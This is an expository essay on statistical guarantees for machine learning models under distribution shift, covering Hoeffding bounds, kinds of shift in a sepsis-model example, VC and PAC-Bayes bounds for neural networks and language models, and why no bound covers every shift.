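# Whether interpretable models and proven error bounds give guarantees for black-box models under distribution shift

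## What a guarantee says and what distribution shift does to it

A guarantee for a machine learning model is a proven statement about how often the model errs, or about inputs on which it cannot err. Distribution shift is any difference between the data on which developers trained and tested the model and the data it receives in use. Most proofs about a model's error assume that no shift occurs. Statisticians, machine learning theorists, medical researchers and safety engineers have studied what remains of a guarantee when that assumption fails, and whether it helps if a person can read the model or has an explanation of it.

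A *model* here is a function from inputs to answers that a computer program has fitted to examples. A hospital risk model, for instance, takes a patient's age, pulse and laboratory values and predicts whether the patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional model of this kind that is accurate and passes its checks at the hospital that developed it (the home hospital). At a new hospital, it is no longer accurate, and its predictions look odd to the doctors. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports similar problems with real models. Models trained on scans from particular MRI machines lose accuracy on scans from others, and systems for diagnosing pneumonia or retinal disease perform poorly on data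 from different hospitals.

The *training distribution* is the probability distribution that produces the training examples and the ordinary test examples. It describes, roughly, which patients come to the home hospital, how often, and with what outcome. The *deployment distribution* is the distribution of patients and outcomes where the model is used. A model's *error rate* is the probability that it answers wrongly on a case from a given distribution, so it depends on the distribution as well as the model. Examples are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) when each is drawn independently from the same distribution, like repeated rolls of one die.

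An *interpretable model* is one in which a person can see how each input affects the output, such as a score that adds two points for a fast pulse and one for age over 65. A *black-box model* is one in which no person can follow how the input leads to the output, either because a vendor hides the process or because the model is too large, like a neural network with billions of numerical parameters. The National Academies committee points out that nobody can inspect the internals of such a network to find the gaps in what it has learned. A *post-hoc explanation* is a simplified account of a black-box model's behaviour, produced after training, such as a ranking of the inputs that most affected one patient's prediction. An *error bound* is a proven upper limit on an error rate, valid under stated assumptions and usually with a stated probability.

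### The simplest guarantee

Suppose the home hospital kept 10,000 patient records out of training, ran the finished model on them and counted 500 mistakes, for a measured error of 5 percent. The true error is the model's error rate over the whole distribution the records came from. It is still unknown, and the question is how far it can be from 5 percent.

Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963, answers this. For $m$ i.i.d. test cases, measured error $\hat p$ and true error $p$,

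$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

Set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$, the risk of being misled that one will tolerate, and solve for the margin:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With $m = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points, so the hospital can claim with 95 percent confidence that the true error lies between 3.6 and 6.4 percent. The 95 percent refers to the random draw of the test set, not to any particular patient. Of all the test sets of this size that the hospital might have drawn, at most one in twenty would give an error rate that differs from the true error by more than the margin.

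The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so a test on 100 patients leaves a margin of 13.6 percentage points on either side. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a slightly wider range than necessary. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives an example with 38 errors in 100 cases, at 90 percent confidence. Hoeffding's formula puts the true error rate between 26 and 50 percent, and an exact calculation narrows this to between 30 and 47 percent.

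The formula holds for any model, from a three-line points score to the largest neural network, provided that the developers fixed the model before they saw the test cases. Opacity therefore does not weaken the guarantee. Wasserman (2015), in *The Role of Assumptions in Machine Learning and Statistics*, recommends much the same procedure (build the predictor on one half of the data, measure its error on the other) and calls the resulting interval essentially distribution free. This means that the interval is valid whatever the distribution is, provided that the distribution is the same in the test and in use.

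The proof shows where the bound depends on the i.i.d. assumption. Let $X_i$ be 1 if the model is wrong on case $i$ and 0 otherwise.

1. For a positive number $\lambda$, consider $e^{\lambda \sum (X_i - p)}$, which is very large whenever the mistakes run well above their expected number. Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its own average, so it is enough to bound that average.
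2. The exponential of a sum is a product, with one factor per patient. The average of the product equals the product of the averages *because the cases are independent*.
3. Each factor has an average of at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$, since $X_i - p$ has mean zero and a range of one. It has mean zero for every patient, with the same $p$, *because the cases are identically distributed*.
4. The choice $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$ gives $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. The same argument for too few mistakes doubles it.

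Independence can fail without anyone noticing. If the 10,000 records came from only 500 patients, with twenty records each, and the model is always right or always wrong about a given patient, the hospital has effectively tested 500 cases, and the correct margin is 6 points.

Anyone who relies on the certificate also assumes that $p$, the error rate for the distribution that supplied the test cases, is the error rate in use. The proof does not support that assumption. The theorem is still true when the model moves to the new hospital, but $p$ is the error rate at the home hospital.

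When a test turns up no failures, a shorter calculation gives a better bound. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ trials in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. If $p$ is at least $\ln(20)/n$, or roughly $3/n$, this chance is at most 5 percent, so $3/n$ serves as a 95 percent upper limit, known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report complication rates of zero, for series of more than 30 patients. After 100 operations without complications, a surgeon can rule out a complication rate above about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, but can't rule out rates much lower than that. This calculation also relies on the i.i.d. assumption, because multiplying the probabilities requires independence and using the same $p$ for every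 trial requires identical distribution.

For 10,000 test cases without a failure, the limit is 0.03 percent, about forty times tighter than Hoeffding's inequality would give but still far looser than some industries require. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, George Pappas, who chaired the committee, says that machine learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, while safety-critical systems call for error rates of $10^{-9}$. By the rule of three, evidence for a rate that low takes three billion independent trials without a failure. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the requirement for flight control as $10^{-9}$ per operating hour, which would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, to support.

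Langford describes independent draws from a single distribution as the only unverifiable assumption in his framework, and the strength of every result in it depends on that assumption. The statistician Andrew Gelman made the general point in 2019 that "a guarantee implies an assumption". On his account, someone who advertises a guarantee that a rival method lacks is admitting to an assumption that the rival does not make. A reader objected that a method may lack a guarantee only because nobody has yet identified conditions under which it works. Gelman accepted the clarification, which does not weaken the practical advice to look for the assumption behind a guarantee. The National Academies committee says that statistical guarantees bounding a network's loss exist, but that their assumptions do not hold in practice.

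### Three promises that sound alike

People use "guaranteed" to mean at least three different things, and switching between these meanings causes a lot of confusion about black-box models.

Hoeffding's inequality and the rule of three give guarantees about an average over a specified distribution. So does conformal prediction, which produces sets of answers that contain the right one in, say, 99 percent of cases. A model with a 5 percent error rate may therefore be wrong about every patient in a group that makes up 5 percent of admissions, and the guarantee would still hold.

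*A claim about every input in a set* doesn't depend on how often each input occurs. For example, a proof might show that, for all adult patients with readings in a stated range, a higher lactate value never lowers the predicted risk. The proof would still hold if the mix of patients changed, but it wouldn't cover patients outside the set. It would also describe only the model's output, which may be wrong for the patient. Levy and Perl cite the standard example, a small network for aircraft collision avoidance whose safety properties researchers verified exactly. They note that this kind of verification requires full access to the network's weights and becomes computationally intractable beyond a few thousand neurons.

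Levy and Perl's own proposal shows how easily the two promises can be confused. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and an input domain. A statistical tool then perturbs sample inputs at random, estimates how often the black-box model fails, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the estimate. Levy and Perl call the result a definitive upper bound on the true failure rate. That rate is an average over random draws, though the mention of a domain can make the bound sound like a claim about every input in it. A certified domain can still contain a rare input on which the model fails badly.

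The record of *a forecast that has been right so far* is evidence, sometimes strong evidence. It becomes a guarantee only once someone adds an assumption about how future trials relate to past ones, as the rule of three does. The National Academies committee describes a racing drone, controlled by a program that learned through trial and error, which beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions easily outperformed the drones.

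### What can differ at the new hospital

Here $x$ is what the hospital records about a patient and $y$ is the correct answer. Their joint distribution factors as either $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$ or $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, and the usual names for kinds of shift depend on which factor changes.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, but the relation between inputs and correct answers, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, the new hospital may have older patients. Suppose the model errs on 2 percent of patients under 65 and on 12 percent of the rest. If 70 percent of patients at the home hospital are under 65, the model's error rate there is 5 percent. If only 30 percent are under 65 at the new hospital, the error rate there is 9 percent. This is well outside the interval of 3.6 to 6.4 percent, even though the model and the meaning of each reading are unchanged.

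Under *label shift*, the frequency of each label, $P(y)$, changes, but the distribution of inputs for each label, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. Butler and colleagues give the example of disease rates that differ between hospitals while symptoms present identically. Suppose that at two hospitals a warning sign appears in 80 percent of patients with sepsis and 10 percent of those without it. If 10 percent of patients at the first hospital and 2 percent at the second have sepsis, a patient with the sign has a 47 percent chance of sepsis at the first and a 14 percent chance at the second. A model that learned the 47 percent figure at the first hospital will overstate the risk for these patients at the second more than threefold.

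*A changed relation between input and answer*, which many researchers call concept shift, means that $P(y \mid x)$ changes for a reason other than a change in how common the disease is. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) attributes such changes to different standards of care between centres, or to unrecorded factors, such as genetic alterations, that matter for the outcome. The meaning of the answer can also change. When the Sepsis-3 criteria replaced Sepsis-2, the definition of sepsis moved from markers of inflammation to markers of organ dysfunction, so a patient with the same chart could receive a different label.

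The last kind of shift is *inputs never seen in training*. If the home hospital treats only adults and the new one has a children's ward, the training data contain nothing about those children, even if the true relation between readings and sepsis stays the same. With scans or video it is hard to tell when this has happened, because in data with so many dimensions every input is far from every other, as the National Academies committee observes. No error bound covers every shift, and the positive results all require some link between the old data and the new. For example, *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) assumes that the two distributions overlap sufficiently on the features that matter.

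Moving a model to a new setting usually causes more than one kind of shift. Butler and colleagues consider such mixed shifts more common than not in healthcare. In their sepsis example, the investigators misdiagnosed the shift. They noticed that the inputs at the two hospitals had different distributions, so they applied a standard correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to patients from the original hospital who resemble those at the new one. The correction barely helped, because the new hospital used different monitoring equipment and the same patient produced different numbers there. The remedy was to calibrate the measurements.

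The mistake is easy to make because a new hospital typically has inputs before it has outcomes. Inputs alone can show that $P(x)$ has changed, but in general they cannot show whether $P(y \mid x)$ has. Knowing that the disease is equally common in both places is not enough either, because the chance of disease given certain features can still differ. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) treats such cases.

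### Three questions for any tool

To assess a tool's guarantee, one needs to know whether it is a claim about an average, a claim about every input in a set, or only a record of past success. One also needs to know which inputs it covers, what assumption it depends on, and whether anyone can check that assumption with the data at hand. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), which draws on the certification work of the Austrian firm TÜV AUSTRIA, calls for similar information: a defined distribution for the application domain, a minimum performance level based on risk, and tests on independent random samples.

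The third question usually takes the most work, because a guarantee tends to rest on several assumptions, some easier to check than others. The tool that Levy and Perl rely on assumes that some of the model's confidence scores follow a bell curve, after a mathematical transformation if necessary, and a standard statistical test on the sampled scores can expose a failure of that assumption. A search of the records will show whether the 10,000 test cases come from 500 patients. Comparing the inputs from the two hospitals will show whether the new hospital's patients resemble the old ones in age and pulse. Checking whether the same readings carry the same risk there requires outcomes, which arrive late and cost money. Nobody can check today whether next year's patients will resemble this year's.

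A held-out test guarantees an average error rate, within a margin, on inputs from the distribution that supplied the test cases, provided those cases are i.i.d. and the model meets the same distribution in use. The new hospital can therefore restore the guarantee without understanding the model. It can draw 10,000 of its own patients at random, wait for their outcomes, count the mistakes, and report the error rate with a margin of 1.4 points. That margin applies only to the period when the patients were sampled. Butler and colleagues note that software updates alone can shift the data that medical imaging systems receive, and the hospital may well install an update the week after it finishes the count.

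## Where classical statistics gets its guarantees and what a neural network lacks

The new hospital can test the model on its own patients, but it has to wait for their outcomes. Statisticians often make claims about cases that nobody has sampled yet, such as next year's demand for beds or the effect of a dose between two tested ones. They assume a formula that relates the input to the answer, estimate its constants from the data, and rely on the formula alone for cases the data don't cover.

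### A line fitted to a curve

Take 100 points spread evenly between 0 and 1, with $y = x^2$ exactly and no noise. An analyst who doesn't know the rule fits a straight line by least squares, the method that minimises the sum of the squared vertical gaps between points and line. The result is

$$\hat y = x - \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

Its $R^2$, the share of the variation in $y$ that the line accounts for, is about 0.94, which most analysts would call a good fit. The textbook 95 percent prediction interval for a new observation at $x_0$ is

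$$\hat y(x_0) \;\pm\; t\,s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}}.$$

Here $s$ is the typical gap between a point and the line (0.075), $t$ is a constant of 1.98 for 95 percent confidence, $n$ is 100 and $\bar x$ is the average input, 0.5. For inputs between 0 and 1, the half-width is about 0.15 and the interval contains the true value about 97 percent of the time, slightly more than the intended 95.

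At $x = 3$ the line predicts 2.83, but the true value is 9. The last term under the root widens the interval for inputs far from the data, but only to a half-width of 0.20, so the interval runs from 2.63 to 3.03. The true value is about 31 half-widths from the interval's centre. The widening term accounts for the error in estimating the slope from 100 points, but not for the possibility that the relation isn't a line, because the formula's derivation assumes a line.

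A careful analyst would catch this mistake by plotting the residuals, which are positive at both ends and negative in the middle. But if each $y$ carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard test for a squared term misses the curve about two times in three, and the interval at $x = 3$ runs from roughly 1.5 to 4.2, still far from 9. Wasserman calls an assumption fragile when it holds for one distribution and fails for another that no reliable test could tell from the first. He lists linearity as fragile, along with sparsity and constant variance.

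Even perfect data between 0 and 1 would not determine the value of $y$ at $x = 3$. A rule that follows $y = x^2$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on produces exactly the same 100 points, so no test on those points can favour either rule, and collecting more points in that range would not help. An analyst sometimes has other grounds for choosing. If $x$ is the time in seconds since someone dropped a stone and $y$ is the distance fallen in units of 4.9 metres, the physics of falling bodies gives $y = x^2$, and a prediction of 9 units (about 44 metres) at three seconds is reasonable for a dense stone that hasn't hit the ground.

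### When the formula is wrong

A model is *misspecified* when no choice of its constants reproduces the true relation. The fitted line still approximates the best straight line for the inputs at hand, but that best line depends on where the inputs lie. The slope of the least-squares line is the covariance of $x$ and $y$ divided by the variance of $x$, and both change with the distribution of $x$. For $y = x^2$ and inputs spread evenly from $a$ to $b$, the slope is $a + b$.

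| Inputs spread evenly over | Best-fitting line | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | $x - 1/6$ | each unit of $x$ adds 1 |
| −1 to 1 | $1/3$ (flat) | $x$ has no effect |
| 2 to 3 | $5x - 37/6$ | each unit of $x$ adds 5 |

The relation between $x$ and $y$ is the same in every row. This is pure covariate shift, and it changes the estimated effect of one more unit of $x$ from one to zero to five. If the true relation were a line, every row would show that line, and a coefficient estimated under one distribution of $x$ would be valid under another. Linearity therefore makes the coefficients in a classical analysis meaningful and keeps them valid when the distribution of $x$ changes.

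Wasserman distinguishes strong from weak modelling. In strong modelling, the analyst assumes the model is true when building the method, interpreting its output and proving things about it. In weak modelling, the analyst uses the model to build a predictor and then drops the assumption. Someone who fits the line in this weak sense can still use a held-out test to bound its average squared error for $x$ between 0 and 1, which is about 0.0056. The bound doesn't apply outside that range, and at $x = 3$ the squared error is 38.

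A neural network extrapolates by a formula, but its user can't defend that formula outside the training data the way a physicist can defend the square law for a falling stone. The common type of network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, computes a function made of finitely many flat pieces. Beyond some point in any direction, the function therefore continues as a straight line. The slope of that line is left over from training on data elsewhere, and nobody chose it because of a belief about sepsis or language.

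### Error bounds for a model chosen from many

Learning theorists instead assume no formula for the relation between inputs and outputs. They ask when a model's error on its training examples is close to its true error. Hoeffding's inequality does not answer this question because it requires a model fixed before anyone looked at the examples, whereas training uses the examples to choose the function that fits them best.

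The standard remedy is to bound the error of every function that the training method could have chosen, all at once. The set of these functions is the *hypothesis class*. If it contains $N$ functions, each has a chance of at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$ of showing a training error more than $\varepsilon$ from its true error, so the chance that any of them does is at most $N$ times as large. Solving for the margin gives

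$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Suppose the home hospital uses a points score with ten yes-or-no items, each worth a whole number of points from zero to five, and a fixed threshold. There are $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, such scores. With 10,000 records and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for a score fixed in advance and 3.3 for one chosen from all 60 million, an increase of only 1.9 points. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each belongs to a class of $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ functions, and the same formula gives a margin of 3,300 percentage points. Theorists call such a bound *vacuous* because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the bound rules nothing out.

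Many classes contain infinitely many functions, so theorists instead count the different ways those functions can label the examples. This count depends on the *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of three, because lines can produce all eight labellings of a triangle's corners but cannot produce all sixteen labellings of any four points. For a class with VC dimension $d$ and a much larger number of examples $m$, the number of labellings grows only like $m^d$, and this count takes the place of $N$. If $d$ is as large as $m$, the class may be able to fit any labels, so a perfect fit is no evidence that a function will predict new examples well.

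Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, point out that a neural network's VC dimension $d$ is typically at least its number of parameters, so a bound of this kind needs at least as many examples as parameters. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images in their split, a first layer of 72 units is enough to make the bound vacuous.

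A *uniform convergence* bound is a margin that holds for every function in the class simultaneously. Such bounds work well for classical methods. Wasserman proves one for the lasso, a form of linear regression with a cap on the total size of the coefficients. Even if the true relationship isn't linear, the lasso's error comes close to that of the best linear predictor under the same cap, and the excess depends on the number of variables only through its logarithm. By his formula, going from 100 variables to 10,000 increases the excess term by about 30 percent.

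### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested theorists' earlier hope that the class of functions a network reaches in practice is much smaller than its parameter count suggests. They replaced every training label in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with one drawn at random, then trained standard networks on the result with unchanged settings. A network with 1.6 million parameters and no added restraint on its weights reached 100 percent training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. It classified 85.75 percent of new images correctly after training on the true labels and 9.78 percent, about what guessing achieves, after training on the random ones. Training on random labels took only slightly longer. A larger network fitted 95.2 percent of a million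 random labels on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The CIFAR10 networks even fitted labels attached to pure noise in place of photographs.

Any bound computed only from the architecture, the images and the number of examples has the same value in both CIFAR10 runs. In the run with random labels, the gap between training error and test error is 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least about 90. The bound is therefore at least about 90 in the run with true labels too, far above the actual gap of 14. Zhang and colleagues apply this reasoning to VC dimension and to *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels on a given set of inputs. Their experiment tests nearly the same thing.

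The classical argument still fails when training is restrained. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, raised test accuracy by at most about one percentage point in the CIFAR10 runs, and most networks still fitted random labels with it switched on, though AlexNet did not. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the networks do not effectively choose from a simple class, because if they did, they should have failed to fit random labels. Yet they do well on natural data. As of 2022, *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* found no satisfactory explanation despite years of effort.

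One possible reply is that theorists should count only the functions that training actually selects on realistic data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that even this can fail. They first computed several published bounds for networks trained on MNIST. As the training set grew, test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$, while the bounds grew roughly as $m^{0.68}$. A bound that loosens as evidence accumulates is a strange kind of bound. (The effect was strongest when training updated the weights after every single example, and weaker with larger batches.)

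The main result concerns a linear classifier simple enough to follow by hand. Each input has a few informative coordinates and a very large number filled with random noise. Training sets the weights by adding up the examples, each multiplied by its label of $+1$ or $-1$.

1. On any input, the informative part contributes 4 to the score, in the correct direction.
2. On a new input, the noise is unrelated to the noise in the training examples. It contributes almost nothing, and the classifier is right.
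3. On a training example, the stored noise matches the input's own noise and contributes about 32, also in the correct direction.
4. Now flip the sign of the noise in every training example. The noise contributes about −32, the total is about −28, and the classifier is wrong on every one of these examples.

Flipping the noise in a dataset leaves the noise's distribution unchanged, so the flipped dataset is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound may ignore a small fraction of unlucky datasets, but it must ignore the same ones for every classifier. Each classifier has its own bad dataset, the flipped version of its training data, so the bound still has to cover most of the bad datasets. The classifier's true error is nearly zero and its error on the flipped data is 100 percent, so any uniform margin must be nearly 100 percentage points. This holds even if the bound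 covers only classifiers that training produces and that have a tiny test error.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in experiments with a wide two-layer network that separates two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple at large scale but has fine irregularities around the training points. Their proof applies to two-sided bounds, the kind that existing techniques give, and does not cover training with explicit regularization such as weight decay. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) makes the more cautious claim that a uniform convergence bound can be valid yet numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly.

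### Bounds that reward short descriptions

The most successful reply gives up treating all functions alike. Before seeing any data, the theorist assigns each function $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with all the weights summing to at most one. Each function then gets its own margin:

$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat R(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $R$ is the true average loss, $\hat R$ is the average loss on the training data and $\Delta$ is the range of possible losses. If all $N$ functions get the same weight, the formula gives back the $\ln N$ of the finite class. If shorter descriptions get more weight, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is roughly the length in bits of the compressed model times 0.69. A model that fits its data and also compresses well then has a small margin, whatever else its class contains. The requirement is severe for small datasets. With 10,000 records, a margin of ten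 percentage points calls for a model that someone can write down in fewer than 300 bits, about as much as 35 characters of text.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply the same idea to a distribution over models. A distribution $P$ over weights is fixed before training, training yields a distribution $Q$, and the margin grows with how far $Q$ is from $P$. Dziugaite and Roy used this in 2017 to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more parameters than examples. They trained networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, then searched for the widest distribution of random perturbations around the trained weights that still classified well. For networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters, the bounds on true error were between 16 and 22 percent. They repeated the procedure on random labels with a network of nearly the same size.

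| Network with one layer of 600 units | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training error (perturbed network) | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Test error (perturbed network) | 3.4% | 50.3% |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 16.1% | vacuous |
| VC dimension, best known upper limit | 26 million | 26 million |

Unlike the VC dimension, the PAC-Bayes bound separates the network that learned from the one that memorised, but it certifies far less than a test on held-out data. On Dziugaite and Roy's 10,000 held-out images, the original trained network had an error of 1.8 percent, with a margin of about half a point. The PAC-Bayes bound is 16 percent, and it applies to a randomised version of the network that redraws its weights for every prediction, which nobody would deploy. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that such bounds are possible because randomising or compressing a network suppresses the fine irregularities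 that make uniform convergence fail.

Useful bounds are harder to obtain for language models, because the models have billions of parameters and the words in their training text depend on one another. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) dealt with the dependence by treating whole documents as the i.i.d. examples. They trained models in a heavily compressed form and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with more than 800 million parameters. A bound is "non-vacuous" here if it guarantees better performance than guessing the next token (a word or piece of a word) uniformly at random. This is a weak standard, and the compressed models produced ungrammatical text.

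*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead of documents, using a version of the inequality that allows tokens to depend on one another. LLaMA2-70B has 70 billion parameters, so it occupies 140 billion bits when each is rounded to two bits. By a rough calculation, the square root in the formula is about 0.2 for a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, but would be about 70 for ten million documents. The bound for LLaMA2-70B was the first for a model that people use and that generates good text.

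The token-level bound covers a narrower case. It limits the average loss when the contexts are kept from the training data and only the next token is redrawn. Lotfi and Kuang's paper states that the bound does not cover different contexts. In the bound's defence, the paper reports a 97.9 percent correlation between an estimate of the bounded quantity and the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tasks. This suggests that the quantity is informative, but a correlation observed across a family of similar models does not extend what the theorem proves. The versions of LLaMA tuned for conversation, which are closer to what the public uses, had looser bounds than the originals.

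Work since then has mostly looked for smaller things to count.

- *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the error of an optimised prompt, with the model itself held fixed. Even prompts are numerous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 50-token prompts and 100 examples, a uniform prior gives a margin of about 170 percent, so the method depends on a prior that favours plausible prompts.
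- *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) builds its certificate from the internal features that a model uses, which a second network extracts. Gemma-2B, with 2 billion parameters, turned out easier to certify than GPT-2 Small with 124 million. The certificates loosened when the calibration sample shrank from 200,000 to 32,000.
- *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) counts only the parameters of a small add-on that adapts a frozen model to a new task. It reports non-vacuous token-level bounds for Llama-2 models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, with the caveat that the theorem does not promise that every adapted model generalises.
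- *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies a refined bound to models that grade the output of other models.
- *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes up models trained by trial and error on tasks whose answers a program can check.

These results show that theory can give quantitative bounds for large models, but they do not cover distribution shift. The definitions in the paper on judges include the usual condition that the data are i.i.d. samples from one distribution, and the theorem bounds the average loss under that same distribution. A bound on next-token loss for text from a web crawl shows that the model has learned regularities of that text. It does not bound the loss on a hospital's discharge notes or measure whether the text is true. Compression doesn't change this. The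 straight line fitted to $y = x^2$ is completely described by two constants and has an excellent bound between 0 and 1, but it is off by more than 6 at $x = 3$.

### Whether AI is statistics

In March 2026 the Royal Statistical Society, Britain's professional body for statisticians, argued in *AI is Statistics* that large language models are complex statistical models and that governments should evaluate them accordingly. The society warned that performance can degrade quickly and unpredictably when inputs stop resembling the training data. Its fourth recommendation is that any high-stakes deployment should include an explicit check on whether the system's inputs are similar to its training data, along with "clear evidence of performance under distribution shift".

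Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that benchmarks are not comparable to established forms of testing, because a test certifies a product only where a causal theory connects the test to later performance. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should protect them at lower speeds, because a slower crash means less deceleration and so less force. Drug trials can recruit patients by weight because pharmacology links weight to dose. Deep learning has no such theory, they say, so no benchmark, however large, indicates how a model will behave on new inputs. Their example is a chatbot in a children's toy that must refuse dangerous requests. A regulator writes six test requests, and the word "help" happens to appear in all the dangerous ones and none of the safe ones. A model that has learned to refuse any request containing "help" passes every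 test, but it answers a request for bomb-making instructions that doesn't contain the word.

The argument holds for extrapolation but not for sampling. Suppose the regulator draws 10,000 requests at random from those that children actually make to the toy, and experts judge each reply. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the failure rate to within 1.4 points, whichever words the model relies on, as long as children keep making the same kinds of request. The calculation needs no causal theory. The six handwritten requests fail as a test because they are few and nobody drew them at random. Stanovsky and colleagues object to representative benchmarks on the grounds that developers modify their models until they pass, so the benchmark stops measuring anything. That does happen, but statisticians know how to handle this reuse of test cases. If a developer fixes 1,000 candidate models in advance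 and scores them all on the same 10,000 cases, the margin rises only to 2.3 points. If the developer keeps adjusting models in response to the scores, the regulator needs fresh cases.

Their two examples also depend on more than the equations they cite. Newton's law gives a smaller force at a lower speed, but concluding that a smaller force does less harm takes a further, well-supported assumption about the car and the people in it. Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that these are simplifications, and that regulators work with the best available causal theory rather than a perfect one. Their claim that the missing ingredient is interpretability is harder to defend. They count linear regression as interpretable because anyone can see which features drive its predictions. The line $\hat y = x - 1/6$ is as interpretable as a model can be, yet it fails at $x = 3$ because its formula is wrong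 there. Crash testers have a theory that is *true* over the range they care about, and a model can be interpretable without being true over the range where it is used.

Most of the tools that the Society's paper lists for diagnosing shift can warn of a shift but cannot certify anything. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs would flag 3 as outside the range from 0 to 1, but they would not estimate the error there. Bootstrapping, which refits a model on random resamples of its own data to see how stable the results are, would be misleading here, because when applied to the 100 points it puts the prediction at $x = 3$ between about 2.7 and 3.0 nearly every time. The Society acknowledges that existing tools need extending, partly because developers generally publish no description of their training data, which makes it hard to check whether new data are similar. It also says that many AI systems cannot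 reason about cause and effect, and it recommends causal methods for assessing them. Its position on causation is therefore closer to that of Stanovsky and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest.

Without a fresh test in the new setting, a supplier can offer results from many earlier settings as evidence of performance under shift. If the sepsis model has kept its accuracy in all ten hospitals it has moved to, the supplier has a sample of ten, however many patients each hospital treated. Ten successes without a failure rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a failure rate above 26 percent among hospitals of that kind. This bound assumes that the ten are a random sample from the same population as the eleventh, but suppliers usually start with hospitals that volunteer.

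## Why no error bound covers every shift

A model's success at ten hospitals is evidence about how it will perform at an eleventh only if some assumption links them. Without such an assumption, no theorem can bound a model's error in every new setting from its training data alone, as an example with cats and dogs shows.

### Two rules that fit the same photos

Aaronson and colleagues imagine a neural network that learns to tell cats from dogs in photos. In every training photo, the top-left pixel happens to be red. The network does extremely well on more photos like these, and then it receives one in which that pixel is yellow.

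The rules "cat" and "cat XOR yellow pixel" both fit all the training photos. XOR means that exactly one of the two statements is true.

| Photo | Answer by the rule "cat" | Answer by the rule "cat XOR yellow pixel" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | cat | cat |
| Dog, red pixel | dog | dog |
| Cat, yellow pixel | cat | dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel | dog | cat |

The two rules agree on every photo with a red pixel and disagree on every photo with a yellow pixel, so a million more red-pixel photos would not help to choose between them. A network can also represent one rule about as easily as the other. The general argument against a universal bound has five steps.

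1. The training data contain correct answers only for photos with a red pixel.
2. Two possible worlds fit these data. In the first, a yellow-pixel photo of a cat should get the answer "cat". In the second, it should get the answer "dog". The second world is absurd for cats, but nothing in the training data excludes it.
3. The training method receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same model in both.
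4. On any yellow-pixel photo, that model is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 100 percent.
5. In at least one world, the error rate is 50 percent or more. A bound that is valid in both worlds can't be lower than that, which is what a coin toss would achieve.

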